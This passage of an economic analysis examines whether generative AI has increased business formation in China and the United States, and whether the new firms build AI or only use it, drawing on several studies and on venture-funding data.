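The estimate is 3.98 without Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, so it does not depend on China's richest regions alone. Among cells that all had AI patents, those with more than eight gained 6.57 more firms than those with fewer, as the paper's explanation predicts. But cells with more patents are probably also busier, so equal percentage growth would also give them more new firms.

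### Smaller firms and a new Company Law

Cai and colleagues see the shift from large to small firms as a sign that AI lets people start a business with less. Small firms made up 34% of new registrations before ChatGPT and 51% afterwards. But the study measures size only by registered capital, which founders could until recently set almost freely. After a 2014 reform, shareholders could promise capital without a deadline for paying it, so one person could, as Yang points out, register a company with 100 million yuan of capital and pay in nothing.

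The rules on registered capital changed during the study. China approved a new Company Law on 29 December 2023, and it took effect on 1 July 2024 (Zhu and Li, 2025, in *The changes in the registered capital system under the new Company Law*). The law requires shareholders to pay the capital they have promised within five years. Caixin's *Five-Year Subscription Period in New Company Law Sparks Controversy* (2024) reported that newspapers filled with notices from companies reducing their capital. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of the Provisions of the State Council* (2024) describes a transitional period for existing companies. Anyone founding a company in 2024 had an obvious reason to promise 500,000 yuan rather than 5 million, whether or not they used a chatbot.

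The study's figures suggest that, at least for large firms, the timing of the fall in entry fits the law better than ChatGPT's release. The study describes large-firm entry as falling from between 2.6 and 3.0 per cell and quarter to about 1.3–1.5, yet its total of 2.94 million large firms after ChatGPT works out at 2.2. Both figures can be right if large-firm entry stayed near 3.0 during 2023 and fell to about 1.4 in 2024, when founders knew about the new rule.

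The law can't explain the whole rise in small firms. New small firms averaged about 1.5 per cell and quarter before ChatGPT and 2.7 over the two years after it. Even if the 2024 figure was 3.2, the highest the authors mention, the 2023 figure would have been about 2.1, so entry began to rise before the law passed. AI could be a reason for that early rise, and so could the reopening after Covid or the small-company tax relief that China extended in March 2023.

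In the paper's checks, small firms also increased when the threshold was 2, 3 or 5 million yuan instead of 1 million. These checks don't account for the law, which discourages large promises at any of these levels. The regression's city-by-quarter terms don't account for it either, because they only remove changes that affect every cell in a city by the same number of firms. Cells with AI patents had about 24 large registrations a quarter, while most others had about one, so the law could reduce the number by more in the cells with AI patents.

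Chen estimated that the fall in registered capital, if real, was very roughly 1.2 trillion yuan a year, compared with total private investment of 25 trillion in 2024. Chen asked whether AI was replacing ambitious start-ups with marginal ones, but also noted that registered capital is only a weakly binding promise. A large part of the 1.2 trillion was probably money that founders never intended to pay in.

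Measures of how people founded these firms that don't depend on capital changed much less. After ChatGPT's release, every 1,000 new firms in cells with AI patents had about 21 fewer shareholders and 16 fewer executives relative to other cells, from averages of about 1,500 and 2,000. About 4 fewer in every 1,000 founders had started another company in the previous three years. The direction of these changes fits the paper's idea of AI as a "cofounder", but if AI often replaced a human partner, the number of shareholders should have fallen by more than 1.4%.

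Among small firms, the share of experienced founders fell by 2.5 percentage points, but this figure is doubtful. The study's average shares are 16% for small firms, 20% for large firms and 27% for all firms. The overall average can hardly be higher than both of its parts unless cells without any small firms were counted as zero. If they were, a quiet cell's recorded share could only rise when it gained its first small firms, which would make the busier AI cells appear to lose experienced founders by comparison.

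The paper also follows people who founded more than one company. Before ChatGPT, the ratio of a new company's registered capital to that of the founder's previous company averaged nearly 10 to one. The ratio fell by about 2 in cells with AI patents, relative to the others, and by about 7 for small new firms. Yang considers this the cleanest evidence in the paper because it compares the same person's choices over time. But the comparison still relies on registered capital, and the new law affected experienced founders as much as anyone else.

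### Restaurants, karaoke bars and software

In separate estimates for each of 96 industries, retail, business services, and "technology promotion and application services" account for about two thirds of the extra firms. The table's last column divides an industry's extra firms by its average number of new firms per cell. It exaggerates every effect, for the reason given earlier, and is useful only for comparing industries.

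| Industry | New firms, 2021–24 | Extra firms per cell and quarter | Extra firms ÷ average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2,020,000 | +1.63 | 2.1 |
| Business services | 1,136,000 | +0.98 | 2.3 |
| Technology promotion and application services | 1,301,000 | +0.87 | 1.8 |
| Entertainment | 137,000 | +0.22 | 4.3 |
| Catering | 199,000 | +0.20 | 2.6 |
| Software and IT services | 504,000 | +0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.3 |
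| Computer, communications and electronics manufacturing | 24,000 | −0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.6 |
| All industries | 12,820,000 | +5.04 | 1.0 |

For its size, entertainment gained more than any other industry with a reported estimate. In Chinese statistics, this category includes karaoke bars, arcades and amusement parks. Restaurants also did well. Both industries had suffered badly under the zero-Covid policy, most of which China abandoned in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reported that output in hotels and catering grew by 14.5% in 2023, nearly three times as fast as the economy, and passenger journeys rose by 66.5%.

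Cai and colleagues rely on their city-by-quarter terms to remove shocks like this. But a reopening brings more new restaurants to busy districts than to quiet ones, and the cells with AI patents were on average about 17 times as busy as the others. None of the placebo tests separates the effect of the reopening from that of ChatGPT. The United States is a useful check because it had no reopening in the same month. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, also found more start-ups there in industries exposed to generative AI.

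The reopening doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Business services gained more than catering in absolute terms, and many of them consist of writing, research and administration that a chatbot can help with. Retail includes online shops, which had stayed open during Covid and can use AI for product descriptions and customer service. Chemical manufacturing also gained a lot for its size, which neither the reopening nor ChatGPT explains very well.

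The authors raise the possibility that government support for AI, rather than AI itself, brought in the new firms. During 2023, cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu introduced subsidies for cloud computing and digital start-ups. The authors address this with the comparison with the five nearest cells, since neighbours share a city government. But a subsidy can cover a technology park and not the next street, and Yang names Zhongguancun in Beijing and Lingang in Shanghai as places where support is aimed at AI districts. Engineers laid off in 2023 may also have registered their own companies near their old offices.

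The result for software is the hardest to reconcile with the paper's explanation. If AI patents identify places where people know how to use AI, software firms should have responded strongly, but Yang observes that the estimate for retail is 29 times as large as the one for software. A shopkeeper can use a chatbot to write advertisements without being near someone who patented an image-recognition method in 2015. It would help to know which of the new firms used AI, but registration records don't show this.

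### How GPT-4o decided what was upstream

Industry codes don't separate AI suppliers from AI users, so the researchers used the description of business activities that every Chinese company must register. They grouped related words from these descriptions into 4,967 topics. For each topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the most important keywords and asked it for scores between −100 and 100. The upstream score covered model development, data infrastructure and computing, and the downstream score covered applications and services to users. A third score rated how much AI could help a small entrepreneur.

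A firm's score is the average of its topics' scores, weighted by how much of its description each topic takes up. Any firm with a score above zero is "high". For example, if 60% of a firm's description concerns data processing, with an upstream score of 70, and 40% concerns food sales, with a score of −80, the firm's score is 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 80 = 10, so it counts as high-upstream. Such mixtures are common because Chinese companies often list activities they might take up one day.

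The authors used these labels to group the firms and ran the same regression for each group. The table also compares each group's share of all new firms with its share of the extra ones, a comparison the authors leave out.

| Group | Extra firms per cell and quarter | Standard error | Share of all new firms | Share of extra firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-upstream | +0.846 | 0.388 | 20% | 17% |
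| Low-upstream | +4.199 | 1.225 | 80% | 83% |
| High-downstream | +3.323 | 0.789 | 52% | 66% |
| Low-downstream | +1.722 | 0.753 | 48% | 34% |

GPT-4o scored high-upstream and high-downstream separately, so a firm can be both, such as a company that runs a data centre and sells an app, or neither. Between 28% and 48% of all new firms must be neither, depending on how much the two labels overlap.

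Cai and colleagues conclude that the boost was "concentrated in downstream and AI-facilitated sectors, but not upstream". Clearly more of the extra firms were downstream than upstream, but the difference is much smaller relative to each side's usual share of new firms. Upstream entry rose almost in line with entry by other firms, and the rise is statistically distinguishable from zero. Allowing for the standard error, upstream firms could account for 2% to 32% of the extra firms, a range that includes their usual 20% share of new firms. The downstream share is also uncertain, at between 35% and 97%.

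A better comparison would use the ordinary mix of firms in cells with AI patents. Those cells probably have more technology companies of both kinds than the rest of China. If so, upstream firms did worse than the table suggests, and the downstream gain was less unusual.

The upstream label is also far too broad. It covers a fifth of all new firms, or about 2.6 million companies in four years, and China can't have gained that many suppliers of chips, data centres, training data and foundation models. The paper compares the labels with the websites of several thousand firms. The words most typical of high-upstream firms included the data industry, communications networks and semiconductors, but also biotechnology, aviation and new energy. The paper takes this as confirmation that the score works. The score does separate technology from catering and landscaping, but a drug developer or a solar-panel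 company is not upstream in AI.

The paper attributes the smaller upstream response to the capital and expertise that chips, cloud computing and data centres require. Those costs are real, but the 0.846 provides little evidence about them. If one high-upstream firm in a hundred actually supplies AI, doubling or halving entry among those suppliers would change the total by about 1% or less, far too little for this regression to detect.

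The industry codes are cruder but easier to interpret. Chipmakers fall mainly under computer, communications and electronics manufacturing, where entry did not rise. Foundation-model developers and AI application vendors would both tend to register under software and IT services, where any rise was too small to detect, although some may register as technology promotion firms. China therefore shows no sign of a surge in AI developers and little sign of one in AI application vendors. Most of the extra firms were shops, service companies and restaurants, which use AI, if at all, only to run their business.

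## Does the evidence from the United States agree?

The American evidence agrees on the main point. Bena and colleagues sorted American start-ups by what they make and found that only 1.3% of those whose products depend on generative AI build models, infrastructure or data layers. Nearly all the rest rely at least partly on models that another company supplies. But the 1.3% is a share of all such start-ups in the sample, not of the extra firms that generative AI brought in. The studies that estimate the number of extra firms can't separate upstream from downstream, and their estimates range from about 4% to more than 20%.

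### An index built from conversations with Claude

To estimate AI's effect on entry, Bena and colleagues compared industries with more and less exposure to it. They started from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, rather than what AI could do in principle. The index gives the share of all conversations devoted to each of about 19,000 work tasks. In December 2024, the most common task was fixing and adapting existing software, at 6.65%.

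Bena and colleagues combined the tasks into scores for 923 occupations, from 0.59 for computer programmers to almost zero for airline pilots. An industry's exposure *E* is the average over its workforce:

*E* = Σ (*s* × *A*)

*A* is an occupation's score and *s* is its share of the industry's jobs. If software developers, who score 0.47, make up a quarter of an industry's staff and everyone else scores close to zero, the industry's score *E* is about 0.12. That is roughly the score of software publishing, the most exposed industry. Computer systems design scores 0.11, computer manufacturing 0.06 and coal mining 0.0008. Taxi services score a surprisingly high 0.04, presumably because ride-hailing companies employ many programmers.

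In the main estimates, an industry counts as exposed if it scores above the median, about 0.004. Car dealers score almost exactly that. The exposed half therefore includes both software publishing and industries that score barely a thirtieth as much.

The conversations date from two years after ChatGPT's release, which could bias the index. If software start-ups had boomed for some other reason, their staff would have asked Claude more programming questions and raised software's score. This probably doesn't matter much, because the ranking of industries is similar to those of two older indices, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, and an index built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot gives similar results.

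### From 3.8% to more than 20%

The smaller of the two main estimates uses the Census Bureau's monthly count of applications for an employer identification number, the tax number that an American business needs before it can hire. After August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, applications rose 3.8% more in exposed sectors than in the others, and applications from corporations rose 5.5% more. The data divide the economy into only about 20 sectors, so "professional services" combines law firms, vets and software consultancies.

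The larger estimate uses Data Axle, a commercial database of businesses, to count new firms in 286 narrower industries from 2020 to 2024. After 2022 the number of new firms rose about 24% more in exposed industries. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 47%.

The method explains part of the gap between the two estimates. The larger estimate gives every industry the same weight, although the median industry has seven new firms a year and the mean is 63. To keep industries with no new firms in the data, Bena and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the number of new firms. An industry that goes from no new firms to one therefore counts as much as one that goes from 99 to 199. The chance of having any new firms rose by 11 percentage points more in exposed industries. If the industries behind that increase each went from none to one, they would account for more than a third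 of the estimated effect.

The firm data also cover a small part of the economy, with about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau's projections imply more than 300,000 new employers. "More than 20%" is best read as a change in the average industry, not as 20% more firms nationwide. The applications data also weight sectors equally, but they cover far more of the country's new businesses, so their increase of around 4–6% is a safer guide to the national total.

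The new firms' locations hint that they are downstream. Bena and colleagues found no relative increase in new firms in exposed industries in California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. The whole increase came from other states, and from firms that were small for their industry. New model developers need a great deal of capital and would probably have appeared in California first.

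### The 45 firms that build models, infrastructure or data layers

Bena and colleagues also examined start-ups one by one, because an industry's exposure doesn't show what its new firms sell. Of the about 260,000 start-ups listed in the Crunchbase database, about 44,000 had enough information to examine. For 21,510 of those, a web search found enough evidence for a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to classify the firm. The model labelled 3,348 firms AI-native and put each of those into one of seven categories.

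| Category | What the firms do | Number | Share of AI-native start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied vertical AI | Sell AI products for a particular industry or workflow | 1,908 | 57.0% |
| Thick integrators | Add substantial software or data of their own to foundation models | 639 | 19.1% |
| Tooling | Sell tools for building, running or monitoring AI | 334 | 10.0% |
| Autonomous agents | Sell systems that carry out tasks in many steps | 322 | 9.6% |
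| Content platforms | Generate text, images, video or other content | 59 | 1.8% |
| Foundation layer | Build models, infrastructure or data layers | 45 | 1.3% |
| Thin wrappers | Sell a simple interface to another company's model | 41 | 1.2% |

The contract-review tool from earlier would be in the first category, or possibly the second.

The 1.3% upstream share depends heavily on definitions. The tooling category includes software for monitoring AI systems, which the BIS economists place in the upstream data-tools layer. Adding all 334 toolmakers raises the upstream share to 11.3%. Other suppliers may be missing from the AI-native group. A company that runs data centres or hires people to label data sells an input to AI, but its own product doesn't depend on generative AI, so the classifier could easily have put it among the 18,056 "traditional tech" firms. If 1% of those firms supply AI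 developers, that is about 180 suppliers, four times the 45 firms counted as upstream.

Classifier errors could also matter. If just 2% of the other AI-native firms actually belong in the foundation layer, the true number of firms in that layer would be more than twice as high, but their share would still be below 4%.

Missing web evidence is a larger gap because it removed about half of the 44,000 firms. If AI-native start-ups were as common among the missing firms as among the rest, about 3,500 would be missing. If foundation-layer firms were also ten times as common among those 3,500 as among the AI-native start-ups with web evidence, the foundation layer would gain about 470 firms, and its share would rise from 1.3% to 7.5%. It would be a majority only if about 97% of the missing AI-native start-ups belonged to it. Some secretive laboratories have nearly empty websites, but well-funded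 model developers attract press coverage. Small application firms that closed within a year are probably at least as likely to be missing.

Timing is a more serious problem when asking who entered after ChatGPT. The sample covers start-ups founded from 2020 to 2024, but the classifier ran in May 2026, so a company founded in 2020 that later rebuilt its product around a language model counts as AI-native. Among classified firms founded in 2023 or later, 42.8% were AI-native, compared with 15.6% overall. But only about 12% of the founders in a related part of the data started their firms in those years. If the same is true of the classified firms, only about a third of the 3,348 AI-native firms were founded after ChatGPT's release. Bena and colleagues don't break the seven categories down by year, so we can't tell from their figures whether the foundation layer's share rose or fell.

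### How many depend on someone else's model

The same classification rated how much each AI-native start-up relies on AI accessed through other companies' APIs. Reliance was high for 43.8% of them, meaning that the core product could not work without an outside model. It was medium for 51.0%, which combine outside AI with substantial software, data or infrastructure of their own. Only 5.2%, or 174 firms, had low reliance.

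Low reliance doesn't mean a firm trained its own foundation model, since at least 129 of those 174 firms are outside the foundation layer. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips may need no outside API, but it still depends on somebody else's model. The ratings are based on public text, not on bills or computer code, and start-ups like to advertise "proprietary AI", so the true level of reliance may be higher than rated.

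Start-ups that use AI in their own operations depend on a similarly short list of suppliers. Bena and colleagues searched company blogs, job advertisements, podcasts and interviews for proof of such use, and found it for about 1,250 firms. OpenAI's products made up 49% of the tools named in these sources, and Anthropic's made up 22%. The coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which both offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, made up another 23%. The firms most commonly used AI for engineering, marketing and operations.

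The count of 1,250 AI-enabled firms is certainly too low, because few start-ups publish a list of the software they use. But almost every company that sells an AI product says so on its website. The data therefore can't show whether AI has helped more firms by giving them a product to sell or by lowering their running costs.

### Nineteen sectors, then eighty-three industries

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) uses the same Census Bureau applications but an older exposure index, which scores industries by how closely AI's abilities match the work people do in them. Scores range from −2.00 for agriculture to 2.04 for finance. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications across 19 sectors grew on average 15.0 percentage points more for each additional unit on the index. Professional services scores 2.81 units higher than construction, so the estimate predicts a 42-point gap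 in growth between them. The actual gap was 39 points, with growth of 46% in professional services and 7% in construction.

With only 19 data points, a single sector can change the result a good deal. Applications from "management of companies", which consists largely of holding companies and head offices, almost doubled from 3,200 a month to 6,300. Without that sector, the published figures give a slope of about 10 instead of 15, which is still too steep to put down to chance. Applications from finance, the most exposed sector, grew by less than 7%.

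The relationship largely disappears when Gallacher divides the economy into 83 industries and gives each the same weight. The slope falls to 3.9, with a standard error of 4.6, and exposure explains less than 1% of the differences in growth. When larger industries get more weight, the slope is 11.3 and statistically significant. Gallacher attributes the difference to noise in the many small industries, where a few extra applications can produce a large percentage change.

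That is a reasonable explanation, and weighting makes sense if the question is how many businesses AI has added. But weighting also means that a few large industries largely determine the result. Professional services is still a single category in the finer data, and it accounts for about an eighth of all applications. The evidence that applications boomed in certain large white-collar industries is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more exposed industries in general attracted more new firms.

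The studies also disagree about when the effect began. Gallacher found that it appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, and became consistently significant only from May 2024. Gallacher's single estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is too small to distinguish from zero. Bena and colleagues found a significant effect from early 2023 that kept growing. Both studies used the Census Bureau's applications, so the disagreement must come from their indices and methods. A late start would fit the arrival of AI agents, which Gallacher suggests lowered the cost of entry more than chatbots did, but agents arrived too gradually for the timing to be strong evidence.

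Many of these applications will never lead to a firm with employees. Gallacher's estimates imply that, in a sector of average exposure, total applications rose by about 13% while those that mentioned planned wages fell by 28%. More exposed sectors did better on both measures. Overall, this still looks more like a boom in self-employment than in companies.

### Start-ups, investors and founders

Gupta and colleagues counted start-ups instead of applications. They divided the country into 8,665 markets, each an industry in one state, such as educational software in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the number of start-ups founded each quarter rose by about 6% in more exposed markets, relative to the others. The new firms were about 7% smaller on average. Total employment across new and existing start-ups hardly changed.

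Investors seem to have spread their money more thinly. The venture capital firms whose first investments shrank by about 12% also made 7–8% more of them, and the total they invested did not change significantly. This fits downstream entry better than upstream entry, because a smaller first investment would not cover the cost of training a frontier model.

However, databases of start-ups can create false trends. Crunchbase and similar services often list a firm months or years after its founding. If investors and journalists were quicker to notice AI start-ups than others, recent data would overstate the AI share of new firms.

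Two related studies from the University of Chicago link AI to more new firms. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Marchesi and Tang found that industries more exposed to AI already had more new firms by September 2023, while closures had not changed. A later dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), used language models to read handbooks and guides for entrepreneurs and score how much AI could help with the early tasks of starting a business in each industry. Firm formation rose by over 10% in industries where AI could help more. The increase came mainly in industries where founders need to experiment, and the dissertation found no sign that AI worked by redirecting capital or filling gaps in founders' skills.

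This score probably comes closer than the other indices to measuring the cost of entry, because it covers what founders do rather than what an industry's employees do. But a model developer and a bakery both need a business plan, so a lower cost of writing one could help firms on either side.

In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) studied who founded firms after the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, when start-ups could not yet rent a general language model. Exposure to AI had almost no overall effect on entry, but among workers with research experience, high exposure raised the annual chance of founding a firm by 58%. By contrast, Bena and colleagues found that after 2022, founders in more exposed industries had slightly less formal education than before, relative to other founders. More of them also described themselves as skilled in AI, so working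 with a rented model apparently takes technical skill but not a doctorate.

Many of the newcomers work alone. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new technology products. Launches increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, and solo founders accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Teams still dominated the top rankings. The launches include some from outside the United States, and some are side projects that will never become businesses.

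### Why "exposed" does not mean "downstream"

Exposure indices describe the work people do in an industry, not what the industry sells. If software developers make up 40% of the staff at both a model developer (upstream) and the vendor of a contract-review tool (downstream), and nobody else at either firm uses AI much, both firms score about 0.19 on Bena and colleagues' index. Official statistics could put both in software publishing, the most exposed industry. Computer manufacturing and data hosting, which supply inputs to AI, are also among the highly exposed industries.

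Exposure can also miss firms that use AI. A courier company that answers its customers with a chatbot uses AI, even though couriers are among the least exposed industries. But actual use is much less common than exposure suggests. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

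Gallacher's figures roughly show where the extra applications came from. Across the 19 sectors, monthly applications rose from about 419,000 in October 2022 to 478,000 in March 2026. Professional services accounted for 41% of the increase, health care for 14% and retail for 12%. The information sector, which includes software publishers and data-centre operators, accounted for only 5%. The upstream share could be higher, because some AI developers register as computer consultancies or research companies, which count as professional services. But most other firms in professional services do legal, accounting, design or consulting work.

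The extra firms can't be mainly model developers, because foundation-layer firms made up about 0.2% of the start-ups that Bena and colleagues classified. If their number had doubled, the total would have risen by only about 0.2%, far less than any of the estimated increases. Almost all the extra firms must therefore be downstream or unrelated to AI.

For the same reason, none of the exposure studies can show whether upstream entry grew faster or slower than downstream entry. The Chinese registrations don't show this either, because the upstream label covered so many firms that don't supply AI.

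Census Bureau data might solve this problem. Applicants for an employer identification number describe their planned business, and Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), in *Starting Up AI*, searched those descriptions for AI. The number of AI-related applications was stable from 2004 to 2011, grew from 2012 and jumped in 2023. According to a presentation published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2024), the researchers looked for businesses that planned to develop or supply AI as well as those that planned to use it, which is almost exactly the distinction between upstream and downstream.

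However, the headline figures combine developers and users. Part of the jump in 2023 may also reflect fashion, since a marketing consultant who would have written "marketing" on the form in 2021 had good reason to write "AI marketing" two years later. Separate annual counts of developers and users through 2026 would be more informative than another exposure index.

### The pandemic, remote work and layoffs

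American business applications fell at the start of the pandemic, then rebounded strongly during 2020, before ChatGPT was released. However, U.S. Census Bureau research found that a larger share of the new applications came from businesses unlikely to hire anyone. If white-collar industries were still benefiting from that surge in 2023, the studies could have measured its effect rather than AI's.

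Bena and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which new firms simply replaced those that the pandemic had destroyed. They divided industries by how many firms had closed in 2020 and 2021, and allowed each group to follow its own trend. Their estimates did not change, and leaving out 2020 made the effect larger. This is good evidence against a simple recovery, but weaker evidence against a lasting change in how people work, because the industries that gained most from that change had relatively few closures.

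Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. The jobs that AI can assist with are mostly jobs that people can do from home, and across Gallacher's 19 sectors the correlation between the two is 0.91. When Gallacher included both in one regression, neither was statistically significant. In the finer data, with 82 industries weighted by size, a 10-point increase in the share of jobs that people can do from home went with about 10 points more growth in applications, while the estimate for AI exposure turned slightly negative and insignificant.

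Gallacher argues that the data can't support such a comparison, because the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of the same computer-based work that exposes an industry to AI. This explains why the two are hard to separate, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. Timing is the better argument for AI. Remote work spread in 2020, but the gap between exposed and other sectors widened from mid-2024, when many employers were calling staff back to the office. Bena and colleagues report no test for remote work, and Gupta and colleagues controlled for it in their estimates of employment but not of entry.

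The third possibility is layoffs. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and other technology companies made large cuts over the following months. Some of the people laid off presumably started businesses, mainly in exposed industries. A 2025 paper by Bao, Lou and Sun focuses on the technology sector. According to Bena and colleagues' summary of it, generative AI may have pushed displaced people in that sector into entrepreneurship.

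Bena and colleagues think that opportunity was more important, because founders in exposed industries became 4 percentage points more likely to come from an employer that was growing very fast, from an average of 10%. The estimated increase for employers that were shrinking fast was 2.7 points. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two are too close and too imprecise to rule out layoffs. An employer's overall growth is also a poor indicator of whether a particular person lost a job there. Founders in exposed industries did not become more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firms, which is somewhat stronger evidence for opportunity.

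Gupta and colleagues checked what happened to people who left start-ups with high exposure to AI. They found no significant increase in the number who became founders, although these were employees of small, young firms and not of companies like Meta. Marchesi and Tang did find that workers in occupations compatible with AI became more likely to move into self-employment, which could reflect either opportunity or the loss of a job. (If AI caused some of the layoffs, the resulting firms would still be an effect of AI, just not of cheaper entry.)

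Founders' accounts suggest that AI helps some of them but is not essential to most. *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, by the small-business payroll software company Gusto, reports a survey in which 30% of entrepreneurs said AI had made it easier to start a business. Together, the studies make it likely that generative AI has increased entry in white-collar industries in the United States by at least a few per cent, but remote work could account for a good part of the estimated increase.

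| Study | What it measures | Main result | Can it tell upstream from downstream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues, applications | Applications in about 20 sectors, 2020–25 | 3.8% more in exposed sectors | No |
| Bena and colleagues, new firms | New firms in 286 industries, 2020–24 | Over 20% more in exposed industries | No |
| Bena and colleagues, classification | What 21,510 start-ups sell | 1.3% of AI-native firms build models, infrastructure or data layers | Yes, but not by year, and not for the extra firms |
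| Gallacher | Growth in applications, 2022–26 | 15.0 points per unit of exposure in 19 sectors; near zero in 83 unweighted industries | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | New start-ups in 8,665 markets, 2021–25 | 6% more in exposed markets | No |
| *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* | Firm formation where AI can assist founders | Over 10% more | No |
| Marchesi and Tang | Firm creation and self-employment, 2021–23 | Increases in both | No |
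| Dinlersoz and colleagues | AI-related applications, 2004–23 | Large jump in 2023 | The application texts might, but the headline totals combine both sides |
| Yan and Zhou | Workers who founded firms, 2007–19 | Almost no overall effect after 2012 | No |
| Kim and Kang | Product launches, in the US and elsewhere | Sharp rise, led by solo founders | No |

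## Who has entered upstream since 2022, and with whose money?

Few new AI firms are upstream, but they have raised a large share of the money. By a rough comparison of two databases, companies that build models and AI infrastructure closed about 1% of the world's AI venture deals in 2025 and raised about a third of the money. Nearly all of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and of these only xAI was founded after ChatGPT's release. Several other newcomers have also trained competitive models. Some companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars, trained models for a year or two and then stopped.

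### How many firms are in each layer

Rishabh and Shreeti identified 1,246 AI producers, of which nearly 700 are American and about 250 are Chinese. The euro area comes next with 59. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to separate producers from users, then reviewed each economy by hand over several rounds and added firms that PitchBook's tags had missed.

The model assigned each firm to a layer using only a short description and some keywords. It was instructed to go by what the firm does, even if the text never mentions AI, so an old company that packages and tests chips can count as an AI producer in the compute layer.

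The paper charts each economy's mix of layers but gives no world total for any layer. The United States, China, the euro area, Japan and the UK have firms in all five, while Taiwan, Switzerland and Sweden have them in at most two. Most of the value of AI firms is in compute in Taiwan and Korea, and in applications in Canada, Israel and the euro area. (The paper lists the UK under both.)

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, do give worldwide counts, though their layers differ slightly from those of the BIS.

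| Layer | Companies in 2025 | How they were selected |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 1,600 | AI software developers in PitchBook with at least $25 million raised or in annual revenue |
| Foundation models | About 85 | Epoch AI's data on language models |
| Compute | About 30 | Specialist AI clouds in PitchBook |
| Chip design | About 20 | Epoch AI's data on AI hardware |
| Chip fabrication | About 5 | Epoch AI's data on AI hardware |

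That is about 19 application firms per model developer. The real ratio must be much higher, because the $25 million minimum applies only to applications. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted 37,664 AI companies worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*.

Model developers make up a larger share of AI companies when a count includes only large firms. They are about 5% of the companies in the table, but 55 of the 286 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) in the Chinese count, or 19%, work on large language models. The definitions differ, but a higher share among large firms makes sense because a model developer needs far more money to operate than other AI companies do.

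The BIS sample's $500 million minimum is a bigger problem for counting downstream entrants than upstream ones, because most application start-ups will never be worth that much. But Humans&, a new model developer, raised $480 million in its first round, according to Fortune (2026). Investors in a first round normally buy a minority stake, so the company must have been worth well over $500 million within months of its founding.

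### Where the venture money went

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital. Firms in "IT infrastructure and hosting" received $109.3 billion of this, and firms in all other industries, from healthcare to self-driving cars, received $149.4 billion. The OECD defines the first category to include both infrastructure companies and model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, so its 42% share is a rough measure of upstream investment that doesn't separate models from infrastructure.

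Model developers took about 41% of AI venture money in 2025, according to figures from CB Insights, another data company, reported by Nexairi Mentis. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took 38% of the total, or $86.3 billion. That leaves about 3%, or roughly $7 billion, for all other model developers worldwide.

If both databases covered the same deals, model developers would have received about 36% of the OECD's total, infrastructure 6%, and applications and everything else 58%. This estimate is rough, and it understates spending on infrastructure because venture statistics don't count spending funded by loans or profits. Companies like CoreWeave mostly borrow, and the largest cloud companies pay for data centres out of their profits.

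Category names can be misleading because sources classify the same company differently. The OECD puts Anthropic under IT infrastructure, the report behind Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* puts it under "horizontal platforms", and S&P Global counts it as a "GenAI application" company (Struta, 2025). *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that such application companies raised about $70 billion in 18 deals. Anthropic raised $65 billion of that, leaving about $5 billion for the other 17, so the total is not evidence of a downstream boom.

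A few rounds also dominate the totals for all venture capital. The table draws on KPMG (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 and SiliconANGLE (2026) for the first half. It also uses *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) and *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

| Period and scope | Total | Share taken by the largest rounds | Source |
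|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, AI firms worldwide | $258.7 billion | Five deals took about 24% | OECD |
| January–March 2026, all start-ups worldwide | $330.9 billion | Ten rounds took at least 62% | KPMG |
| February 2026, all start-ups worldwide | $189 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo took 83% | Lazarus |
| January–June 2026, all start-ups worldwide | $510 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% | SiliconANGLE |
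| January–June 2026, all start-ups in the US | – | Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% | Dina |

The typical AI deal is much smaller, with a median of $5 million in 2025 in the OECD's data. The mean was $35.8 million, which implies about 7,200 deals. Crunchbase counted 66 deals worth $88.9 billion in what it calls foundational AI, according to AlgeriaTech. The 1% of deals and third of the money given above come from these figures.

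AlgeriaTech also reports 24 foundational deals worth $178 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace there would be 96 deals in 2026, up from 66 in 2025 and 52 in 2024, so both the number and the size of rounds are growing. AlgeriaTech concludes that the number of deals has fallen, but it compares one quarter with a full year. The 21 first-quarter deals that didn't involve OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI averaged about $290 million. These figures count funding rounds, not firms, and the category includes some infrastructure companies, so there are fewer new model developers than deals.

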